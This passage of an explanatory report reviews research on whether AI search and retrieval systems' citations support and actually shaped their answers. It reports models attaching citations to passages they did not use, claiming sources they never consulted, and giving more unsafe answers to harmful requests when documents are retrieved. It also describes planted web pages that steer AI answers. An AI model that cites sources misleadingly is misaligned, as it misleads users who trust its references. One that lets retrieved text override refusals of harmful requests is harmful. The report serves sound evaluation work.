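| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but a growing share of them included a claim that the cited passages did not support. The New York Times and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* both reported the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, when they are shares of all the overviews. Among correct answers alone, the proportion with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% (37 ÷ 89) to 60% (56 ÷ 94). Both articles also put overall accuracy at 85% for Gemini 2 and 91% for Gemini 3, but those figures come from a larger sample of 4,326 searches.

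The accuracy gain on the matched questions is about eight answers, which could be partly luck, but the larger sample shows a similar gain. The number of correct answers with unsupported claims rose by about 30, which is harder to attribute to chance. Webb does not report whether the newer overviews made more claims. If they did, that alone would have left fewer overviews fully supported.

This change made checking sources a worse way to find mistakes, although Gemini 3 made fewer of them than Gemini 2. Suppose a reader treats any unsupported claim as a warning that the main answer may be wrong. Even if every incorrect overview contained such a claim, only 11 of every 48 warnings (23%) would have pointed to a wrong answer with Gemini 2, and 6 of every 62 (10%) with Gemini 3. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, described the problem to the New York Times: "Even when the answer is true,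 how can you know it is true?"

A better model might produce this pattern because it has memorized more, so it more often answers from memory and then links to a related page, as in the "Berlin" example. Gemini 3 Pro's drop on FACTS Grounding is consistent with this explanation, but Oumi's test cannot confirm it because nobody outside Google knows which text the model received.

### Objections to Oumi's figures

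Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The second complaint is reasonable because, according to The Decoder, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong in an earlier screening. Google therefore probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary searches.

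Errors in SimpleQA's answer key could distort the 91% accuracy figure but not the 67% figure, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the cited passages and did not use the answer key. The effect on accuracy may be small, since Webb reports that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made from about a quarter of the questions.

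Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi++, and a high rate of unsupported claims makes such detectors look necessary. It had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so outsiders could not repeat the test with the same judge. Oumi checked the judge by hand on 25 accurate overviews, a small sample of about 75 claims at three per overview, and reported no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

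*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) independently compared the older, public version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements from health overviews. The model and the coders disagreed on 19 statements, and on 16 of those the coders found support where the model had found none. If HallOumi++ is also too strict, the true share of supported claims in Oumi's study is higher than 67%.

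The most important limit is that Oumi checked only the linked passages. Gemini may have drawn a claim from another paragraph on the same page, or from a page it did not cite, and Oumi would count that claim as unsupported even if it was grounded. The study therefore measures how often the linked passages support Gemini's claims, which is useful to readers who follow the links to check them. It does not show how often Gemini made something up.

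### Checking whole pages

Xu and colleagues avoided some of these problems. Over 40 days in spring 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending on Google and collected 7,583 overviews. They used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

| Relation between claim and cited pages | Share of claims | Example |
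|---|---|---|
| The pages do not address it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS, a ticket seller that no cited page mentions |
| The pages contradict it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the source describes a flyby |
| The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, when one source gives 2023 |

Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 Grok verdicts, but Grok had missed about 17% of the facts in the overviews when it split the overviews into claims. The pipeline also excluded social media pages, so it could not confirm claims that came from Facebook or Reddit.

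These results also undermine the New York Times article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The newspaper seems to have applied Oumi's error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, but only 13.7% of the trending searches produced an overview, although 64.7% of those phrased as questions did. At the 13.7% rate, the same calculation gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour. The true number is probably lower, because SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard.

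Agnoli and colleagues studied health questions, where a wrong answer can do more harm. In September 2026 they entered 3,610 HealthBench questions into Google and received AI overviews for 96.4% of them. One question came from a parent asking whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

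| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches | Health questions |
| Text that could support a claim | The linked passages | Any page the overview cited | The pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, public version |
| Claims with support | 67% | 89% | 47%, or about 57% after correction for the judge's strictness |

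The estimates differ so much partly because the questions differ and partly because each team set a different standard. Xu and colleagues used the most generous of the three tests, accepting support from any cited page. Agnoli and colleagues' 57% is imprecise, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. It also excludes factual statements with no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews.

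As with the legal answers, many answers can contain an unsupported claim even when most claims are supported. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' study averaged 13 claims each, so if each claim had an independent 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of overviews would be fully supported (0.89¹³). The real share is probably higher, because unsupported claims are likely to cluster in the same answers.

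Agnoli and colleagues also graded the health overviews against criteria written by doctors and found almost no relationship between the quality of an answer and how well its citations supported it (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39.2%. The researchers suggest that the sources may have been poor, or that Gemini may have relied on its training or added citations after writing the answer, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

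The accuracy measure may also have hidden a relationship between accuracy and citation support, because omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and citation support depends only on what an answer includes. But where the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one. High-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, were also more likely to get an overview without any sources (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones).

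The two teams disagree about the quality of Google's sources. Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in overviews had higher credibility ratings than ordinary first-page results, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agnoli and colleagues found that health overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on universities and government agencies, and that their sources scored slightly worse on four of six quality criteria. Both may be right, since Xu's team rated whole sites on all subjects while Agnoli's team rated individual health pages. Xu's team also found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so choosing more credible sites would not by itself prevent unsupported claims.

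### News questions in 14 languages

Questions about the news are especially hard because the facts change while old pages stay online. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested such questions in a BBC-led study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added questions about local news. A total of 271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

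The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the common questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
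| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the average rate of sourcing problems would have been about 18% instead of 31%. Yet Gemini was about as accurate as the others, and all four assistants had serious accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. A buyer who compared them only on accuracy would have missed that Gemini's answers were much harder to verify.

Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about fires in Los Angeles, Gemini listed the causes "according to CBC News", but none of its five links went to CBC. The wording of the test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". Gemini seems to have credited CBC in response to the instruction without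 finding the articles.

The other assistants also attached irrelevant links. Perplexity's answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations" because they suggest careful research but do not support the answer.

Outdated information caused many of the factual errors. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. It also told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. The article was real and the source reputable, but the information was almost 20 years out of date. News archives have to keep old material, so an assistant must check the dates of the articles it retrieves.

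The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. In one answer, Perplexity treated missing coverage as evidence. It found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not.

The broadcasters have a stake in these findings because AI assistants compete with them for readers, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between products, but not general hostility to AI. The free models the broadcasters tested are also out of date. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen to 37% by mid-2025, from 51% about six months earlier. That comparison probably understates the improvement, because the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants.

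In its press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat seems to have appeared. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in an international survey were using chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

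### Pages written to influence the answers

When a system can draw on any public page, anyone can try to change its answers by publishing one. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this by publishing a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. A day later, Google listed him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited his victory. ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the story, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

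Like the Bonn answer taken from an outdated text, Google's answer was false but fully supported by its source. Google replied that most such examples involve searches people would not make. That fairly describes the hot-dog question, which probably had no honest page to compete with Germain's. But companies have used the same method on searches that matter to their business. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes firms that published lists naming themselves the best in their field, which AI Overviews then cited as authoritative. Marketing specialists had reported the practice by May 2025.

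A year later, Google clarified that its spam rules cover its AI answers, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Its definition of spam now includes attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses". This gives Google grounds to demote or remove a page that makes such an attempt, but only after detecting it, while an organisation with an approved corpus can keep the page out from the start.

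Governments also publish content aimed at people who use these systems. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, found that nearly 18% of 300 chatbot answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. Some of its questions were deliberately slanted, so the figure does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. In a later test, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots directly for news from Russian outlets under European Union sanctions. According to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026), three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after finding web pages that described the outlets as sanctioned.

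## Experiments on how models use retrieved documents

Comparing an answer with its sources can show that they agree, but not that the model took the answer from them. So nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini writes its search overviews from the linked pages or from memory. Researchers study how a model uses its documents by changing them and seeing how the answer changes. They have tested whether a cited passage shaped the answer, whether models abstain when the passages are insufficient, and whether retrieval weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests.

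### Moving a citation with a few copied words

Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised if the model produced a statement from memory and then looked for a document to match it, as in the "Berlin" example. They tested for this in Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then copied some of the words it had cited, usually two to four, to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A fragment such as "Emperor penguin" states no fact by itself, so adding it should not make the model cite the altered passage if its citations are based on content.

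Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random. The figure was 57% when the model had judged the passage relevant without citing it, and 55% when it had already cited the passage for something else.

These percentages need a comparison, because the model might have cited the altered passage even without the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. They calculated:

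Effect of the copied words = share citing the passage with them − share citing it without them

The comparison mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the copied words, the model cited these passages in 100% of cases, because the researchers had picked only passages it already cited. With the copied words added, it cited them somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate doesn't show that the copied words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations attached to the copied statement, which should avoid most of this problem, but they had no comparison to confirm it.

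Passages that the model had retrieved but not cited gave a cleaner test, because their citation rate without the copied words was zero. Adding the copied words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web text. In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered correctly and cited an article about Heath Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

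Khan and Bhuyan's rates are much lower than 57%, but they used a different model and chose the copied words differently. They also counted every case, while Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original statement. The results therefore don't show that one model cites more faithfully than the other. A more innocent explanation is also possible, because the copied words were in the altered passage and a model told to answer only from its passages might have cited them to follow that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applied.

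In the same study, Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-7B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did slightly worse on one of the four sets. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. The result makes sense because the rewards didn't depend on citations. But Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same fixed passages, so they can't rule out that the agents cite more faithfully than the original model when they do their own searching.

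### Changing a fact and asking again

Copying words into a passage tests how a model picks a citation, but not where it got the answer. The model might have read Ledger's name in the right article and then attached the citation by matching words. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where the answer came from by changing a fact. For example, if the retrieved passages gave 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, their software would replace it throughout with a false year, such as 1961, and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it now answers 1961, and relied on memory if it still answers 1986.

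They put 800 questions to each of six open models and examined the answers containing a number that also appeared in the passages.

| Model | Answers from memory | Answers from memory that had a citation | Answers from the passages that had a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
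| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a passage about as often when they had answered from memory as when they had used the passages. A citation is therefore not a sign that the model used the cited passage.

Both models answered from memory more often when the software moved the date further. With changes of two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 8.5%. With changes of 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%. An absurd date is a good reason to doubt a passage, so part of the rate reflects sensible resistance to false information. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included both the altered figure and the one from memory, with an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. They may be the best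 answers for a user, because they reveal the conflict.

Small details of the procedure also affected the results. An early version of the software changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Leaving the titles unchanged roughly doubled the measured rates.

The same conflict between memory and documents arises in deployment whenever a rule changes after a model's training, and the model is more likely to answer from memory on subjects it already knows. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 13.2% of the answers it could also produce without documents, but only 2.9% of those it couldn't. A model should therefore be less likely to override a document about a company's own notice period than one about a well-known tax rule or drug dose.

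### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues also looked for ways to detect answers from memory without changing the documents and querying the model again. A standard entailment model, of the kind used to score citation support, did no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is true for ordinary documents, where a remembered answer usually matches the passage, so comparing the two texts can't show where the answer came from. But it can't explain their test result, because the altered passages no longer contained the remembered number. The entailment model missed a plain contradiction that a stronger judge might have caught.

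Another approach is to delete a document and measure the effect on the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses deletion to estimate each document's influence and reports it separately from answer quality and citation accuracy. But deletion reveals little if another passage contains the same fact or the model already knows it. ContextCite, which deletes many random combinations of text, did no better than chance at identifying which of Qwen2.5-7B's answers came from memory, with an AUROC of 0.507.

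The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the documents, and averaged an AUROC of 0.79. Even these mainly detected which answers the model could give from memory, rather than which ones it did. Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220 answers it could have given from memory. When Abbas and colleagues used their detector to flag suspect citations, at most 45% of the flags were correct. Yu and colleagues' internal monitor doesn't solve this problem either, because it checks for answers that deviate from the documents, and an answer from memory can match them.

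The most direct test of whether a model uses a retrieved document is still to change a fact in the document and ask the question again. This requires no access to the model's internals. An operator could alter a few figures in a copy of its corpus and check whether the answers change to match. Abbas and colleagues tested no model above about 15 billion parameters, and Khan and Bhuyan tested only models based on Qwen2.5-7B. Neither study shows how often the leading commercial models of late 2026 cite documents they did not use, and there seems to be no published replication on those models.

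### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss examined the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it add a citation. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

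The model's early layers matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Components in the middle layers then combined this signal with others, and disrupting one of these components removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. The model's internal state at the word "Kampala" was not among the strongest influences on citation, though it should have been crucial if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The model seems to decide whether to cite through a partly separate process that relies on matching names, which would help explain why a few copied words can change which document it cites.

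The researchers could also adjust this process. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a more strictly selected set of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On questions that required several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%. These adjustments made the model cite more appropriately, but they don't prove that it used the documents it cited.

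Van Dort and Heuss studied only one model and traced its citations mainly with one document at a time. They did not trace how the model produced the answer itself, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with citing.

### What each citation design guarantees

Developers can try to tie an answer to its source by changing when the system chooses the evidence or how it presents the citation.

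| Design | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer, then search for sources | Nothing about how the model reached the answer | The citation cannot reflect the source of the answer |
| Write the answer and citations together | Nothing, though the citations may be faithful | The model may cite a passage because it shares a few words with the answer |
| Choose documents, then write with all of them still visible | The model chose its evidence before writing | It may answer from memory or from another document |
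| Choose sentences, then write from those alone | No other retrieved text influenced the wording | The model may add facts from memory, or the selection may omit an exception |
| Return exact passages as citations | The cited text exists in the source | The passage may not support the answer or may not have influenced it |

Choosing documents early does not ensure that a model cites the right ones. Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, then drafts an answer without citations, and then produces a version with them. All the passages remain available throughout, so the final step can still attach a citation to the wrong one.

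A stricter evidence-first system would select sentences and give the writing model only those. If the handbook assistant received just the sentence about eight weeks' notice, no other passage could shape its answer. But the selection might leave out the adoption rule, and the model could still add something from memory. Wallat and colleagues expect designs that plan the evidence first to be more faithful, but they tested only Command R+.

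Citation interfaces that return exact passages, such as GopherCite's quotations and Anthropic's citation feature, prevent invented quotations, but a model can still recall an answer first and then select a genuine sentence that matches it. None of these experiments tested whether exact-passage citations are more faithful than ordinary ones.

An operator that needs a stronger guarantee could show the user the retrieved passage instead of a generated answer. Every word would then come from the document, though the system could still choose the wrong passage and the user would have to interpret it.

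### When the documents are insufficient

A grounded system should decline to answer, or answer only in part as GOV.UK Chat does, when its documents don't settle the question. Joren and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient if a reader could derive a plausible answer from it. The answer need not be true, so last year's handbook could be sufficient for a question about notice periods even if they have since changed. A system can therefore check whether passages are sufficient before it has an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of sufficiency matched people's on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

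Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not the only model in their study that abstained less with retrieved passages than without them.

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is desirable, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any relevant-looking text may make a model more confident, even if the text doesn't answer the question.

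The models often answered questions correctly, partly from memory, even when the retrieved passages were insufficient, so an operator who blocked all such answers would also block correct ones. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the model abstain when the combined score was too low. The largest gains in accuracy on the questions the models answered ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the questions. Blocking is still the better choice for a service that has promised to answer only from approved documents, because a correct answer from memory would break that promise.

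Training models to abstain proved harder. The researchers replaced some answers in the training examples with "I don't know". The retrained models often gave more correct answers, but still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro et al., 2025) is a larger test in which people labelled over 35,000 retrieved passages as relevant, merely related, outdated or unknown. When the passages were insufficient, the best model, GPT-4o, declined to answer only 31.1% of the time. No model scored above 60% on a measure that penalises answers for using irrelevant or outdated passages, a failure that simple groundedness scores would miss.

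*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on altered versions of questions that leading models had answered well. The 176 kinds of change included removing a key fact, adding a contradiction and making a name ambiguous. Minor changes left the question answerable, to catch models that were too cautious. After more serious changes, the model had to decline and give the right reason.

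With one document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, declined correctly 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its rate was 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate at 47.4%. Larger models and longer reasoning did not help.

These scores overstate the danger to users, because a model that declined for the wrong reason counted as a failure. In the single-document test, GPT-4o answered in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, although it often misidentified the problem. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, which would make it of little use as a staff assistant.

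GPT-4o therefore seemed to answer too readily in *GaRAGe* and abstain too readily in *RefusalBench*. The tests used different documents, and *RefusalBench* gave the models a set of refusal codes, which may have led them to abstain more often. An operator can't assume that a model will abstain as often with the operator's instructions and documents as it did in a published test.

Training also affects how often models decline to answer. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, four models built from the same base model received identical passages and instructions, but on one set of questions they declined between 33% and 52% of the time. The agent that declined most often may have done so because it was trained to search again.

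Later results are more encouraging. In Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test, for example, correct abstentions rose with retrieval. *BERAG* (2026) describes a system for questions about images that has an explicit option to decline when none of its retrieved documents fits. With five documents, its decisions about whether to decline were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 72.3% for a version without this option. The search often missed the right document in this test, so declining was often correct, and the results may not carry over to a system with better search.

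No one seems to have published *GaRAGe* or *RefusalBench* results for the leading models of late 2026. Those models may abstain much more reliably than the ones tested earlier.

### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, but retrieval can make unsafe answers more common. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study for the financial data company Bloomberg, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and used an automatic judge to identify unsafe answers. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, and most of those gave many more unsafe answers.

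Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained harmful answers to the questions, so harmful documents were not the main cause. The table separates those sets from the harmless ones for five of the models.

| Share of answers judged unsafe | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
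| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents were the most dangerous, but they were so rare that most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers (81.8%) followed harmless documents. Even one retrieved document could change a model's behaviour. Gemma's low figures are misleading because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given, compared with less than 5% for every other model.

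An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that models sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose, and sometimes added dangerous details from memory despite instructions to use only the documents. The failure to stay within the documents, which Abbas and colleagues measured with dates, can therefore also weaken safety. An and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely covers summarising documents, so a model given that task may concentrate on being helpful, but they did not test this explanation.

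The percentages also depend on how An and colleagues defined "unsafe". Their definition included some financial advice and some legal advice of the kind a legal research tool is meant to provide. They acknowledge that a different use would need a different definition, so the percentages do not measure the risk of any particular product.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) partly replicated the study on five small open models. They chose the documents themselves, which let them separate the effects of harmful information, a related topic and extra text. For each question, a model received no documents, documents including one with the harmful answer, harmless documents on the same topic, or unrelated documents.

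All five models gave the most harmful answers when a document contained what the user had asked for. Harmless documents on the same topic clearly increased harmful answers in Qwen2.5-7B and slightly increased them in Phi-4. In the other three models, harmful answers stayed roughly at or below their usual level. The models behaved most safely when given unrelated documents, so extra text alone does not explain the increase.

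The replication therefore supports the main warning but suggests that harmless documents make fewer models unsafe than An and colleagues' results implied. The two studies used different questions, models and judges, so it is unclear whether newer safety training explains the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because asking the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service and could have led to a ban. There seems to be no replication on the leading commercial models of 2026.

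An operator can't rely on a safety score measured without documents either. The models' safety ranking mostly stayed the same when An and colleagues added retrieval. But in the newer study, Qwen2.5-7B was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe with documents on the topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend testing the whole system, including any filters on its questions, documents and answers.

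Such a test should also record why a model refuses. When given unrelated documents, models often declined because the documents lacked the information, not because the request was harmful. Refusals of this kind offer no protection once someone adds a document that contains the answer.

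## Whether people check the sources, and who answers for errors

A citation exposes an error only if a reader opens the source, notices that it doesn't match the answer, and acts differently. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on these steps. Nearly every study measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether they doubted or checked it. These distinctions matter because someone may distrust an answer without checking it, or open the right page and miss the mistake. If nobody catches the error, a court may have to decide who is liable for it.

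### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment with 303 people in March 2024. (A different Ding and colleagues compared automatic scorers.) Participants typed ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered each in at most three sentences. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. The citations led either to pages that a Google search had found for the finished answer or to random pages found for other people's questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

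| Citations shown | Answers rated | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

The difference between one citation and five was too small to distinguish from chance. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

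They concluded that even random citations increased trust, but the increase in these figures is only about 0.13 points over no citation. Given how widely the ratings varied, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 points, and it is larger if we account for each person giving ten ratings. The increase could therefore be due to chance. It is still worrying that people trusted answers with links to unrelated pages no less than answers with no links.

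One reason is that participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). A check meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the page's address, so the measure does not show whether anyone opened or read the page. Among people who saw one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five.

People who checked also tended to trust the answer less. Each extra point of trust was associated with a 0.058 drop in the measure of checking. The researchers suggest that doubtful people check more, but an irrelevant address could also have caused the doubt. If it did, the effect didn't last, because people who had checked a random citation showed no clear loss of trust in later answers. Nobody graded the answers for correctness, so the experiment can't show whether the trust was misplaced or whether checking caught any errors.

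### How often people click

Participants in an experiment know they are being watched and may check sources more than usual. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, used a month of browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages.

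They also clicked ordinary results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits versus 15%) and more often ended their browsing session there (26% versus 16%). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same data, found that both differences remained after adjusting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The paper makes no causal claim, because searches that produce a summary may differ in other ways.

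Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land. The method does have weaknesses, since Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some people may have seen a different page in March. Pew also counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary. But even if it missed four clicks for every one it counted, people would have opened a source on only 5% of visits.

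Clicks are also a poor measure of whether people check answers. Someone who wants a shop's opening hours may have no reason to verify them, and someone who clicks may only want to read more. Others may check an answer on a site they already know instead of clicking the citation.

People question chatbots more often than these click rates might suggest. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a model to classify replies in two large collections of real conversations. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges where they replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. But a user who asks "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same system. The answers often gave users nothing else to check. The chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but wrote out a web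 address in only 1.33%. The records don't include clicks or people who doubted an answer and left without replying.

### Interfaces that make checking easier

Few people open sources, but researchers have also tested what people notice when they do. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong, for example by moving a Scottish study to Alberta. Each participant could consult the whole article, three paragraphs chosen by matching words, or an explanation written by the model that had extracted the answers.

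Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 81% to 86%, but this hides a large difference in how many errors people caught. If *a* is the share of judgements that were right and *c* is the share of answers that people accepted, then:

Share of wrong answers caught = (*a* − *c* + 0.3) / 0.6

For the group with three paragraphs, *a* was 83.1% and *c* was 64.7%, so that group caught about 81% of the wrong answers. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated this way.

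| What people could consult | Average time for a correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

People with the explanation worked fastest and were just as confident as the others, but they missed more than half of the errors. The study design put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check the answers. A model instructed to look for errors would probably have helped more.

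The paragraphs saved time without clearly reducing accuracy, though they may work less well for complex answers. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with an explanation. They may also have been more accurate than those with the paragraphs, but that difference could have been due to chance. A few paragraphs can leave out the evidence needed to judge a summary, just as the handbook assistant's search can miss the adoption rule.

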